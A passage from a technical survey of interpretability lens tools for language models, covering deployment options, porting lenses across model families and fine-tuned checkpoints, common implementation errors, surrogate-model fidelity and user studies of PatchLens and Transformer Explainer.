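A local web application such as *MicroLens* lets the user run the same steps from a browser page, while a program on the same computer runs the model. On a laptop with an M2 Pro processor and 32 GB of memory, Gemma-3-4B with its J-lens takes 1 to 4 seconds for prompts of 12 to 49 tokens. An edit takes 4 to 6 seconds, even though it reruns only the layers above the edited cell. The model's computation can't explain the extra time, so projecting and comparing the grids probably accounts for much of the wait.

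The *LM Transparency Tool* uses Streamlit, which turns a Python script into a web page. Streamlit reruns the script after each click, and the program keeps no record of the session, so it needs a cache to avoid rerunning the model. Streamlit had no component for the graph of heads and blocks, so the developers built one with D3, a drawing library, and React, a library for interactive pages. They tested the tool on models of up to 30 billion parameters, the largest of which take 60 GB at two bytes per parameter. It runs only on a single machine. The tool gets its hooks from TransformerLens, whose next major version will remove the old loader. Anyone reviving the tool should therefore install a 2024 version of TransformerLens.

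LM-Debugger has more parts. Geva and colleagues used React to build the page for following a prediction, and connected it to a small Python server that runs the model. The search page is a separate Streamlit program that sends keywords to Elasticsearch, a search engine that holds the index of value vectors. The team built this index in advance, with about 98,000 entries for the GPT-2 model in their demonstration. Having the index ready makes searching fast, but a user who fine-tunes the model has to build a new one. Whoever maintains the tool also has to keep several programs working together.

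### A browser client and a shared service

Llama-3.1-405B needs about 810 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter, far more than any laptop has. PatchLens can display it in a browser because the model runs on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service that keeps large models loaded and lets many users share them. Neuronpedia's J-lens page is also a browser client for a model that runs remotely.

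With nnsight, a user sends an experiment to NDIF by adding `remote=True`. The library turns the instructions into a graph, encodes it as JSON and sends it to the server. The server combines the graph with the model's computation and returns only the values the user asked to save. A lens tool can also put the final normalization, $W_U$ and the selection of top tokens into the graph. For the Colosseum prompt on the 70B model, doing so reduces the reply from 205 MB of logits to about 64 KB. At 60 MB per second, the speed of one network Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used, the logits would take more than three seconds to arrive.

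With a remote model, the user doesn't wait for the weights to load, but communication adds a roughly constant delay to each request. In their measurements on models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, those with about 3 billion or more were faster to patch through NDIF than by loading the weights first. They also compared NDIF with Petals, which spreads a model's layers over many volunteers' computers. The two were about equally fast for plain runs, but NDIF was much faster for patching because Petals had to send the states to the user's computer for editing and back.

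NDIF users share one model. To prevent them from damaging it, NDIF applies each edit to a single run and gives users no direct access to the weights. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, Anthropic's internal system Garçon lets researchers run arbitrary code, so each researcher needs a separate copy of the model.

The tool sends the user's prompt to the service's computers, which rules out confidential text unless the user trusts the operator. An institution can avoid this by running its own server, since NDIF's code is public. Lincroft and colleagues acknowledge that not every project can accept depending on the service. If it closes or drops a model, the tool can no longer use the affected models.

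### A small model inside the browser

Transformer Explainer runs GPT-2 Small entirely in the browser, so it needs no model server. Cho and colleagues converted the model from PyTorch to ONNX, a file format that other programs can run. The model takes up about 500 MB at four bytes per parameter. The page downloads it in pieces, several at a time, and stores it in the browser's database, so the user waits for the download only on the first visit. For people with slow connections, the page includes five example prompts with results computed in advance.

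PyTorch hooks don't work on the converted file, so the developers have to decide before the conversion which internal values the model will return. A logit lens would need little computation, about 39 million multiplications per readout. A J-lens would add only 28 MB, but its readouts on GPT-2 may be poor.

Lincroft and colleagues also describe a tool, AnimatedLLM, that shows only stored results. It can cover much larger models without a server, but users can't enter their own prompts.

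| | Speed | Model size | Privacy | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook library | Fast once the model is loaded | Whatever fits the user's hardware | Prompt stays on that hardware | Programming skill and compatible library versions |
| Local web application | 1–4 s per prompt for *MicroLens* on a laptop | Up to 30 billion parameters tested in the *LM Transparency Tool* | Prompt stays local unless others host the page | The user's hardware and maintained code |
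| Browser client on a shared service | No loading, but a delay for every request | Up to 405 billion parameters in PatchLens | The operator receives the prompt | The service and its list of models |
| Model in the browser | Long first download, no network delay afterwards | GPT-2 Small in Transformer Explainer | Prompt stays in the browser | An up-to-date browser and enough memory |

A local application is usually the best choice for confidential prompts, even if it means using a smaller model. A shared service is better for a class without suitable computers, provided the teacher has a fallback in case it goes down.

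### Lenses across several graphics cards

A laboratory running a 70-billion-parameter model itself has to divide it among several graphics cards. In tensor parallelism, each card holds a slice of every large matrix and computes part of every layer. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) presents a logit lens built for this arrangement and tested on four cards with 48 GB of memory each.

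As the model generates each token, the software saves only the newest token's vectors, from three places in each layer: the attention update, the feed-forward update and the state after the layer. When the text is complete, it projects the saved vectors in batches and writes the top tokens to a JSON file. The results therefore leave out the earlier words of the prompt. To inspect "um" in "Colosseum", for example, a user would have to change the recording step.

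For *T* tokens, *L* layers, states of width *d* and *C* kinds of vector, the software has to store

$$T \cdot L \cdot d \cdot C$$

numbers. With 1,500 tokens on Llama-3.1-70B, that comes to 1.97 GB for each kind at two bytes per number, or 5.9 GB for all three. The full logits would take 92 GB. The four cards have 192 GB between them, of which the weights occupy 140, so the vectors fit and the logits don't.

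Desai and colleagues report these running times, excluding the time to load the model:

| Model | Tokens generated | Time | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, older method | 500 | 833 s | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 500 | 20 s | 25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 500 | 30 s | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 500 | 25 s | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2,500 | 125 s | 20 |

The older method is the team's reimplementation of LogitLens4LLMs, which runs the model again for every layer. The 8B model has 32 layers, so avoiding those reruns could explain most of the 42-fold gain. A fairer baseline would generate the text normally and record all states in one extra run.

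The reported figures also need checking before anyone uses them to plan hardware. The summary gives a speed of 20 to 100 tokens per second, but the speeds in the tables range from about 17 to 29. One table's caption still includes a note to replace dummy values with measured results. The steering experiments list layers 35 and 62 of the 8B model, which has only 32 layers. The team also claims to reduce memory use by up to seven times but reports no memory measurements.

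The paper's text gives 75 seconds for generating 1,500 tokens with the 70B model, but a table gives 61.3. The cards have to read all 140 GB of weights for each new token, which takes about 46 milliseconds at their rated 768 GB per second each. Generating all 1,500 tokens would then take at least 68 seconds, so 61.3 can't be right unless the software generates several tokens per read, which the paper doesn't mention. The memory formula is sound and useful for planning, but the speeds are at best a rough guide.

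Desai and colleagues also apply the softmax only to the top tokens. Three tokens with a true probability of 0.002 each would appear as 0.33 each, so a spread-out distribution at an early layer can look fairly concentrated. The software has already computed all the logits by then, so it could easily normalize over the full vocabulary before discarding any.

### Faults and their symptoms

A lens with a programming error usually still runs and fills the grid with words, some of which look reasonable, so developers need to know what each kind of error looks like.

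Off-by-one layer errors usually come from the numbering differences described earlier. The state after Gemma's twentieth layer is row 20 in *MicroLens*, which counts the embedding as row 0. LM-Debugger numbers layers from zero and would call the same layer 19. In TransformerLens, the state is both the output of block 19 and the input of block 20. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists that input as `hook_in`, and older code calls it `hook_resid_pre`. If the wrong layer's state is used, every word appears a layer too early or too late. A fitted lens may hide the error, because a matrix fitted for one layer often works passably on the next.

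Comparing two different prompts that contain the same token, such as "of", can show whether the rows are labelled correctly. In models such as Llama and Gemma, which don't add position vectors to the embeddings, the embedding row should give identical readouts for "of" in both prompts. If the row labelled "after layer 1" also gives identical readouts, it actually contains the embedding. The last row can be checked against the model's output.

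When a tool applies the final normalization twice, the error often affects only the last row. The Transformers library can return all hidden states without hooks, but for Llama and GPT-2 it has already normalized the last one in the list. A tool that then normalizes every state gets the last row's probabilities wrong and the earlier rows right. If the whole grid is wrong, the normalization's gain may already be folded into $W_U$, as it is with the older TransformerLens loader. The final normalization can also be missing because of a setting, since the *LM Transparency Tool* lets users turn it off.

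Reduced precision causes smaller errors. Many models run in bfloat16, a two-byte format that can store numbers between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. Two tokens with logits of 20.02 and 20.05 therefore tie, and their order in the list is arbitrary. One step changes a token's odds relative to another token by 13%. Typical symptoms are exact ties and top tokens that differ between computers. Converting the state, the final normalization and $W_U$ to four-byte numbers before projecting removes the ties but not the errors from earlier layers.

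Those errors can grow in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks. A tiny difference may change which blocks the model selects. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002 in the logits of one such model, Mixtral, at half precision. A test requiring exact agreement with the original model would fail in this case even if the lens worked correctly.

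A stale cache returns stored results that no longer match the settings. The grid may stay the same after the user switches checkpoints, or an edit may seem to have no effect, which users can easily mistake for evidence that the model ignores the edited state. The cache key in the pseudocode therefore includes the checkpoint, the precision and all edits as well as the tokens. A cache of finished readouts also needs the lens and its version in the key. To test for a stale cache, a developer can replace the state at the last position of the last layer with one from another prompt. The prediction must then change to that prompt's prediction. If it doesn't, the software is either showing an old result or putting the edit in the wrong place.

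## Moving a tool to another model

Changing one line in a configuration file is often enough to make a lens tool load a different model. The grid then fills with words, whether or not the lens still follows that model's own last steps. Before porting a tool, it helps to sort its parts by how much they depend on the model:

| Part of the tool | On a new model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, charts, ranking, cache, projection formula | Keep | They work with the states and logits of any transformer |
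| Module names, type of normalization, output bias, embeddings, soft-capping, tokenizer, order of blocks | Write an adapter for each model family | Every family has these parts, but in different forms |
| Fitted lenses, neuron labels, search indexes, chosen layers | Make again for each checkpoint | They depend on the trained weights |

An adapter is a piece of code that gives the rest of the tool the same functions for every model, such as "state after layer 12" or "apply the final normalization". In the Transformers library, for example, Llama's layers are in `model.layers` and GPT-2's are in `transformer.h`. Llama uses RMSNorm, while GPT-2 uses full layer normalization with an offset. GPT-J also adds to each token's logit its own fixed number after $W_U$. If a tool leaves out this output bias, its last-row logits are off by the same amounts on every prompt, which makes the error easy to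 recognize.

The tokenizer determines the columns of the grid and the words a user can track. "Rome" has a different token number in each vocabulary, so a tool has to store pinned words as text and look them up again in the new model's vocabulary. Many models expect a special marker at the start of the text. Leaving it out or adding it twice changes the states at all positions.

A label such as L17D4005 in LM-Debugger doesn't generally carry over to another model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out that reordering a feed-forward block's neurons, along with their weights, doesn't change what the model computes. Fine-tuning starts from existing weights and normally keeps the order, so old labels are a reasonable first guess for a lightly fine-tuned copy, but they still need checking because the value vectors may have changed.

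Layer choices don't carry over either. In Gemma-3-4B, edits at a country's name stop working after layer 21 of 34, but other models may have a different cutoff, both in layer number and as a proportion of depth. Thresholds have the same problem. *jspace lenses*, solarkyle's collection of J-lenses, includes a classifier that uses J-lens features to predict whether an answer is wrong. It was useful on other Gemma models without retraining (AUC 0.74 to 0.78), as long as each feature was rescaled for each model.

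### Model features that break a simple port

Gemma 2 limits its logits with a step called soft-capping, which comes after $W_U$:

$$z' = c \tanh(z / c), \qquad c = 30$$

Soft-capping the logits never changes the order of the tokens, so a tool that omits it ranks them correctly but shows the wrong probabilities. For example, the cap reduces logits of 25 and 20 to about 20.5 and 17.5, which makes the first token about 20 times as probable as the second instead of 148 times. Direct logit attribution still works, but the contributions add up to the logit before the cap. Gemma 3 dropped soft-capping, so an adapter that treats all Gemma models alike will be wrong for some of them.

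Gemma 2 and 3 also normalize each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. A hook on the attention module therefore records a vector that the model never adds, and the recorded updates don't sum to the state. Value vectors pass through the same extra normalization, so a neuron's label should account for that normalization's gain. These models store each gain as its difference from 1, so a tool has to add 1 before using it. They also multiply the embedding by the square root of the state's width, a factor of about 51 for Gemma-3-4B. A tool that takes the embedding straight from the table therefore starts with a vector that is far too short.

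In models with parallel attention and feed-forward blocks, such as GPT-J, a tool written for Llama may add the attention update to the incoming state and display the result in a row as the state between the blocks. The row looks plausible, but the feed-forward block never receives that vector, so the adapter should hide the row.

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a hook on a single expert (one of the alternative feed-forward blocks) records only the tokens that the model sent to that expert, perhaps three of the ten in the Colosseum prompt. The program may then stop with a size error or put readouts in the wrong columns. Hooking the layer's combined output avoids this. A neuron's label in these layers also needs an expert number, and its contribution has to include the weight that the model gave to that expert.

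Quantized models store their weights in fewer bits, often four. Their states are still ordinary vectors, so a lens works as before, but the stored matrices may contain packed codes instead of usable numbers. A tool that projects value vectors must unpack these codes first, or it will fail with a size error or produce meaningless words. Quantization can also change the model's behaviour. InTraVisTo's control panel shows a 4-bit Mistral, so the digit-reversal error that Brunello and colleagues investigated may not occur in the full-precision model.

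Qwen3.5 replaces attention in some layers with Gated DeltaNet, which carries a running memory from token to token. These layers have no ordinary attention weights, so trying to draw an attention map for them produces a blank map or an error. A lens can still read the states at these layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* explains that this works because a DeltaNet block's last matrix writes to the residual stream, as an attention block's does. A tool that searches only for modules named "attention" will miss the DeltaNet blocks' updates.

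Looped models run the same layers several times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) first fitted a J-lens to the final state of one such model, Ouro. The lens showed only punctuation throughout the first three loops, even though those loops were not empty, because the derivatives vanished between one loop and the next. In another model, Huginn, the derivatives reached across only about two loops. The paper therefore fitted several lenses with nearer targets and compared readouts at equal distances from those targets.

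Image tokens have no row in the embedding table, so a text-based grid labels all 256 columns of a Gemma 3 image with the same placeholder. Gemma 3's image tokens can also attend to later tokens of the same image, so a display like PatchLens's cone would leave out states that affect the selected cell. solarkyle loads a Gemma 4 model through a class for images and text, but its lens was fitted only on Wikipedia text, so its readouts at image positions would need separate tests.

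### How existing tools handle the differences

The *LM Transparency Tool* connects its display to TransformerLens through a class called `TransparentLlm`. The tool comes set up for GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. Adding another model that TransformerLens supports takes one line in a configuration file, plus a path if the weights are the user's own. For an unsupported model, a programmer has to write a new version of the class that supplies everything the tool displays, down to single neurons, which is a lot of work for someone who only wants a logit lens.

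An intermediate class also protects the tool from changes in its libraries. When TransformerLens removes its old loader, a programmer can connect the class to the new one without changing the display. TransformerLens' *Getting Started* explains that the old loader used one implementation for many GPT-style models, so analysis code kept working when the user changed the model's name, but the implementation was hard to read. The newer TransformerBridge covers more than 50 architecture families.

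Wang took a more direct approach in LogitLens4LLMs and wrote hooks for just two model families. This is quick to build and easy to follow, but each new family needs its own hooks. The published formula for a layer assumes that the feed-forward block follows attention, which rules out parallel blocks. It also omits the incoming state from the final sum, so anyone who ports the tool from the formula will get the wrong states, though the code may well be correct.

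*MicroLens* finds a model's layers automatically and works with GPT-2, Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma, Phi, GPT-NeoX and most similar models. This is the most convenient approach for users, but finding the layers doesn't establish how their outputs combine, so a new model family still needs testing even if the grid appears immediately.

InTraVisTo decodes with its blend of the embedding table and $W_U$. Brunello and colleagues chose not to use trained decoders because they thought these would add complexity and possible errors. Since the blend needs no fitting, the tool is easy to move to a new checkpoint. But GPT-2 and Gemma use the same matrix for the embedding table and $W_U$, so blending changes nothing and the default display is a logit lens. If the lower rows look different after a move from Mistral to Gemma, the change of decoder may be responsible.

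An intermediate class with a short list of required functions is the best choice for a new tool that has to support several model families. Automatic detection can fill in the module names, and anything beyond the hidden states, such as attention maps, can be optional.

### Reusing a fitted lens after fine-tuning

Fine-tuned copies of a model have the same width and number of layers, so a lens fitted on the original will load without an error. The evidence is mixed on whether its readouts are still accurate.

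Belrose and colleagues tested a tuned lens from LLaMA-13B on Vicuna-13B, a chat model made from it. They copied the affine maps but used Vicuna's unembedding matrix. On chat data, the copied lens did about as well as one trained on Vicuna. On general text, its divergence from the model's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher. If a token averages four bytes, that worst case is more than one bit per token, which isn't negligible. The copied lens still did much better than the logit lens.

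A J-lens test gave a less reassuring result. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) took a lens fitted on the base version of OLMo-3-7B and applied it to three later checkpoints. The first had learned from example answers (SFT) and the second also from comparisons between answers (DPO), while the third was the final model. The researchers read layer 23 while the models processed written-out additions, such as "9 + 1 (carry) = 10". They decoded each state twice, once with the checkpoint's own final normalization and $W_U$ and once with the base model's. These are the median ranks of the number that came next in the text:

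| Position and decoder | SFT | DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the carried number, checkpoint's own | 1,136 | 33,643 | 49,591 |
| Before the carried number, base model's | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Before the result, checkpoint's own | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Before the result, base model's | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both decodings use the same states and Jacobian matrix, so the large gap at the position before the carried number must come from combining the old matrix with the new decoder. The same combination worked well at the other position, so a user who tested the lens only there would have concluded that it transferred.

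The researchers selected the test's 30 passages for their strong effect on the models' later reasoning. Nobody fitted a new lens to the later checkpoints, so we can't tell from this test whether refitting would solve the problem. Ranking the next token highly is also not quite the purpose of a J-lens. In one passage, at the position just before the carried "1", the base model's decoder ranked forms of the word "carry" in the top five places and "1" only 82nd, yet "carry" is an informative readout.

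*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* used the base model's lens and decoder for every fine-tuned copy of Qwen3.5-4B, so differences between readouts can't come from the decoder, and one fitted lens works for any number of copies. With the base model's J++-lens, the method ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour among the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. However, the decoded directions came from weight changes, so the result supports reusing a lens to compare models more than to read a single state.

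Other developers avoid using a lens on a model it wasn't fitted to. *Jacobian Lens Playground* hides lenses that exist only for a base model, on the grounds that using them with the chat version would invalidate them. The developer solarkyle fitted a separate lens for a Gemma 4 model modified not to refuse requests, even though the standard version already had one.

A tool can reasonably offer a base model's lens for a first look at another model, with a label naming the checkpoint the lens came from. If the tool also uses the base model's decoder, it needs an exception for the last row, because only the inspected model's own normalization and $W_U$ reproduce that model's output.

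### Where to get a lens

In July 2026, Neuronpedia counted 36 models with ready-made J-lenses, and its developers asked for contributions, especially for larger models and other families. The files are in the *jacobian lens* collection under the permissive MIT licence, but the collection's page doesn't give a current total. The collection includes GPT-2 and the base and chat versions of every size of Gemma 3, but only the base version of some other models, such as OLMo-3-7B. *olmo-3-7b-jlens* was meant to supply the missing lenses for that model's later stages, but it began as a placeholder with no files.

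Individuals have also published lenses. The five from solarkyle cover Qwen3.6-27B and four Gemma 4 models, one of which is a mixture of experts. Each entry names the exact revision of the weights. Every collection should do this, because a publisher can update a model without renaming it. Google's terms for Gemma also apply to the Gemma lenses, so a lens can have a different licence from the code that uses it.

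Fitting a new lens for a small model is practical at home. *jspace-lenses* describes a lens for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B that took one night to fit on an Apple M4 laptop, about nine minutes for each of 40 prompts. The lens files work with Anthropic's code. *Jacobian Lens Playground* suggests about 100 prompts for a first lens and includes a script that can resume an interrupted fit and publish the result. The research group EleutherAI also hosts *tuned-lens*, a 9.59 GB collection of ready-made tuned lenses.

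### A porting procedure with tests

Each test below detects errors that the others can miss, so a port should pass all of them:

1. Record the model's exact revision, the precision, the tokenizer and the library versions. Check that any fitted lens names the same revision.
2. Fill in the adapter from the model's configuration and code. Look up the type of normalization, the way gains are stored, the output bias, any soft-capping, the order of the blocks and any scaling of the embedding.
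3. Match the last layer. With the logit lens, compare all the logits in the last row with the model's own, at several positions.
4. Add up the updates. In every layer, the incoming state plus the recorded updates must equal the outgoing state, apart from rounding. The first layer that fails shows where to look.
5. Run a prompt with a known readout, or compare the states with those from a second library.
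6. Make an edit with a known result, and check which cells change.

For the third step, *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) provides reference values. In its main tests, the cosine between the last-layer readout and the model's own was at least 0.99999 in all 60 runs. With reduced precision, including 4-bit weights, it was at least 0.9992. A cosine of 0.9992 still allows a difference of about 4% of the vector's length, which is enough to reorder nearly tied tokens.

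The cosine also ignores scale, so the test should compare the logits themselves as well. In the three-token example without a gain, a tool that skips the normalization would get a cosine of 1 but show the wrong probabilities. For a quantized model, the reference is the quantized model's own output, because the original model's output may differ.

Adding up the updates is the best test for errors caused by Gemma's extra normalizations, overlooked DeltaNet layers or the missing term in Wang's formula. These errors may not affect the last row, because a tool can record the complete states correctly while recording the updates incorrectly.

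*MicroLens* provides reference results for the known prompt on Gemma-3-4B-it. After "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the J-lens should show "Texas" at the last token at layer 25 and "Austin" at higher layers. At the "Dallas" token, "Texas" should be the top word from layer 28. If a port fails this test but passes the earlier steps, the fitted lens is the likely cause. Replacing its matrix with the identity must reproduce the logit lens exactly. Anyone who writes new fitting code can also compare its result with automatic differentiation on a toy model. *anthropic s j lens a research engineer s analysis* did this and found differences below one in a million.

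The same prompt can be used to test the edit. Swapping "Texas" for "California" at "Dallas" in layer 21, with a strength of 4, should change the answer from "Austin" (92%) to "Sacramento" (89%). No cells should change except those in later layers at the same or later positions. If the predictions at an earlier word change, the edit was applied in the wrong place or the model doesn't use a purely causal mask.

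On a model without published results, it is better to start by copying the whole state from a second prompt, trying each layer in turn. If copying works at some layer but the J-lens swap works at none, the hooks are probably fine, and the problem lies with the lens or the chosen words. Small models need gentler edits: Neuronpedia's developers found it easy to make the edits too strong and got better results by swapping in fewer layers.

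### When an open model stands in for a closed one

No adapter can connect a lens to a model whose hidden states are unavailable. To understand a closed model, outsiders sometimes study an open one and assume the two work alike. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how far this assumption holds for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each model they computed the log-odds, which is the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other. Some closed models provide the numbers this requires. The researchers then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed, to measure what each answer depended on. They compared models by $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. These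 are the medians over pairs of models:

| What they compared | Median $r^2$ |
|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answers | 0.718 |
| Effects of removing a sentence | 0.451 |
| Effects of removing a single word | 0.168 |
| Average attention, open models only | 0.904 |

So models that agree on an answer can depend on different parts of the text. Users of visual tools could be misled especially easily by attention patterns, which were very similar across models. One model's pattern explained only about 0.2% of the variation in how removing text affected another model.

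The gap between answers and reasons partly comes from pooling all the questions, because two competent models both lean towards "yes" when the correct answer is yes, and this raises their overall agreement. Among questions with the same correct answer, the medians were much closer, at 0.498 and 0.428 for "yes" and 0.407 and 0.429 for "no". When both models answered correctly, they agreed more on the effects of sentences than on the log-odds.

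A stand-in can still be useful for some prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for counting shared words. On the remaining prompts, it was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts on which it was reliable.

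Chlenski and colleagues recommend measuring the agreement for the specific task and kind of explanation. Someone using a Qwen grid to explain a closed model's answer could at least remove parts of the prompt and check that both models respond alike. Matching responses would support a claim about which words matter, but not about the layer at which an answer forms, because the closed model's output doesn't show what happens in its layers. The researchers tested only classification, not open-ended writing. Even the check for matching responses is impossible with some closed models, and the researchers had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because neither gives users log-probabilities.

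## What users learn from these tools

Users can misunderstand the model even when a tool passes every test in the porting procedure. Few researchers have checked whether people understand a lens display. Most of the direct evidence comes from three studies that Lincroft and colleagues ran while developing PatchLens. The participants in all three had little or no background in AI research.

### The workshop

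Before designing the tool, Lincroft and colleagues taught the logit lens to 13 philosophy graduate students at a summer school. The students worked through a notebook tutorial on Llama-3.1-8B and then explored a question of their own. Nine of the ten who finished found signs of something interesting in their own prompts. One saw near-rhymes such as "aroo" in the middle layers before the model predicted a proper rhyme. But the student who found "steward" in the middle layers, as described earlier, didn't know how to draw a general conclusion about the model from one prompt.

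Ten of the 13 students were at most slightly familiar with heatmaps, and students struggled to connect the axes of the usual heatmap to the residual stream. Several asked for a display that followed the prediction token by token. To answer simple questions in the notebook, students also had to read function signatures and chain Python calls, and one produced more plots than they could look at.

An unplanned discussion of why the model predicts a token at every position took up much of the session. Several students also doubted that the lens was relevant to their questions, because the workshop used a base model rather than an assistant that writes whole answers.

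One student called the lens "only a partial view". When asked what they would want from a tool, several students described a way to test whether the model uses what the lens shows, though they had not been taught one. PatchLens includes activation patching for this reason.

Most students felt they understood text generation better afterwards, but some, who had been the most confident at the start, became less confident that they could explain it. Lincroft and colleagues interpret the drop as a healthy correction, since the same students were making competent observations. They may be right, but people who start near the top of a scale have more room to fall than to rise. Several students also said they trusted the lens because of the instructors, not because of anything in its output.

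### The pilot

Ten students from a later year of the summer school tried the first complete version of PatchLens for two hours, with a worksheet and a short introduction by an instructor. Nine of them filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Their scores ranged from 32.5 to 75, with a mean of 51.9, below the usual benchmark of 68 for acceptable usability.

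Nine people are too few to measure usability precisely, so Lincroft and colleagues used the answers mainly to find problems. The students could operate the interface but needed outside help to find their way around it, and several had already forgotten the difference between the lens and patching. The developers added a walkthrough inside the tool and linked explanations from each view. They turned down two requests. They kept the dense grid, which two students found crowded, because it shows the progression across layers at once, and they kept patching to one cell at a time to keep the idea simple.

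### The randomized comparison

In the third study, Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned adults recruited online to a guided tutorial in PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer. Everyone in the study was interested in generative AI and had no formal training in it. After using the tool, they rated the experience, answered 13 multiple-choice questions and rated how well they could explain each topic. The analysis covers 61 people:

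| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13, mean | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding, 1 to 5, mean | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Different prompts run, total | 211 | 27 |
| Mental demand, 0 to 10, median | 7 | 8 |
| Mentioned trouble operating the interface | 34% | 10% |
| Mentioned unfamiliar terms or missing background | 9% | 45% |
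| Mentioned trouble understanding what the display meant | 38% | 24% |

Both tools scored below the usability benchmark. PatchLens scored 59.1, up from the pilot, but the increase doesn't show that the changes worked, because the two studies had different kinds of participants and only the pilot had an instructor.

Of the four experience ratings, only mental demand differed clearly between the groups. Ten PatchLens users rated it below 7, compared with two Transformer Explainer users. The last three rows of the table come from short written comments, which two researchers sorted into categories. Their independent codings agreed less than is usually considered reliable, and they settled the differences by discussion.

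Lincroft and colleagues conclude that PatchLens users struggled with the interface and Transformer Explainer users with the material. The division is less clear than that, because more than a third of PatchLens users had trouble with what the rows, cells or values meant (last row of the table), and understanding these is a large part of the material for a lens tool.

### What the knowledge scores can show

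Transformer Explainer users answered 1.22 more questions correctly on average than PatchLens users (95% confidence interval, 0.34 fewer to 2.78 more). Transformer Explainer's true advantage could therefore be sizeable or zero, but a PatchLens advantage of more than about a third of a question is unlikely.

Lincroft and colleagues calculated that a study of this size would reliably detect only differences of 2.20 questions or more. It would usually miss a real difference of one question, so the result is not evidence that the two tools teach equally well.

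The groups also differed before they started. The Transformer Explainer group was more interested in learning about AI, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, while the PatchLens group used generative AI more often and had seen more about it in the media. Six people were excluded after assignment, four of them because they had changed their answers to get through the screening. Lincroft and colleagues repeated the comparison in several ways:

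| Analysis | PatchLens minus Transformer Explainer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | −1.22 | −2.78 to 0.34 |
| Without the question about "weights" | −0.91 | −2.36 to 0.54 |
| Without the easiest question | −1.13 | −2.65 to 0.39 |
| Adjusted for two of the initial differences | −1.28 | −3.07 to 0.51 |
| With the six excluded people | −0.54 | −2.08 to 0.99 |

A quarter of the gap comes from the question about "weights", which asks what changes inside a model when a prompt contains three solved examples. The correct answer is that the model treats the examples as input and its weights stay the same. Transformer Explainer teaches the word "weights", but the PatchLens tutorial doesn't, so a PatchLens user could have understood the idea and still picked a wrong answer.

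Nobody took the test before using a tool, so the scores don't show how much anyone learned. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair. PatchLens users scored above chance on every topic, but they may have already known some of the answers, since 52 of the 61 participants used generative AI at least several times a week.

The test also had to be fair to both tools, so it covered subjects such as chatbot memory, context limits and false statements. None of the 13 questions required interpreting a lens readout or a patch, so the study doesn't show whether PatchLens users would correctly explain what "Rome" means in the cell for "um".

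### Feeling informed

The two groups rated their understanding almost equally, but PatchLens users got 57% of the questions right and Transformer Explainer users 67%. When Lincroft and colleagues converted the five-point ratings to a 0–100% scale, they found that PatchLens users overrated themselves by about 5 percentage points and Transformer Explainer users underrated themselves by about 10.

The size of these gaps depends on how the ratings are converted to percentages. Someone who knows nothing would still score about 25% by guessing. If the lowest rating therefore counts as 25% instead of 0%, PatchLens users overrated themselves by about 14 points, and Transformer Explainer users were about right. With either conversion, the PatchLens group was more confident relative to its score than the Transformer Explainer group. Fifteen participants gave the same rating for all nine topics, so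 the ratings are weak evidence of which topics people thought they understood.

Cho and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in their own evaluation of Transformer Explainer. They assigned 90 non-experts to the tool, a blog post or a video, for up to 45 minutes each. Tool users answered 73.3% of seven questions correctly, significantly more than either other group. People who watched the video rated their understanding about as highly as tool users did but scored as low as the blog readers, so self-ratings are a poor measure of how well a tool teaches.

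Cho and colleagues started their evaluation with 128 people and excluded 38 for reasons such as failing simple questions about the material or spending five minutes or less on it. Their result therefore applies to people who made an effort, not to everyone who opens the page. Like Lincroft and colleagues, they tested people right after the session, so neither study shows what anyone remembered a week later.

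### Who writes their own prompts

The gap of 21 people against one is the largest difference between the PatchLens and Transformer Explainer groups, and some of it comes from how the tools start. PatchLens displays nothing until someone runs a prompt, and each unit of its tutorial includes a suggestion to try one of your own. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place, and nine of its 29 users never ran a prompt. The other 20 ran 27 prompts, all but one of which extended that sentence.

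In Cho and colleagues' evaluation of Transformer Explainer, 26 of the 30 people who used the tool named interactivity as one of its most helpful features, and many singled out entering their own text.

PatchLens users mostly took a question from the tutorial and changed its content. One tutorial prompt refers to a favourite colour the user supposedly mentioned earlier, to show that the model knows only what is in the prompt. A participant turned this into "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". Fourteen people made up their own arithmetic patterns after seeing one. Lincroft and colleagues suggest that beginners are held back more by lacking a template to vary than by unwillingness to explore. If so, a tutorial's examples also determine much of what its users will investigate by themselves.

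### Trusting the display too much

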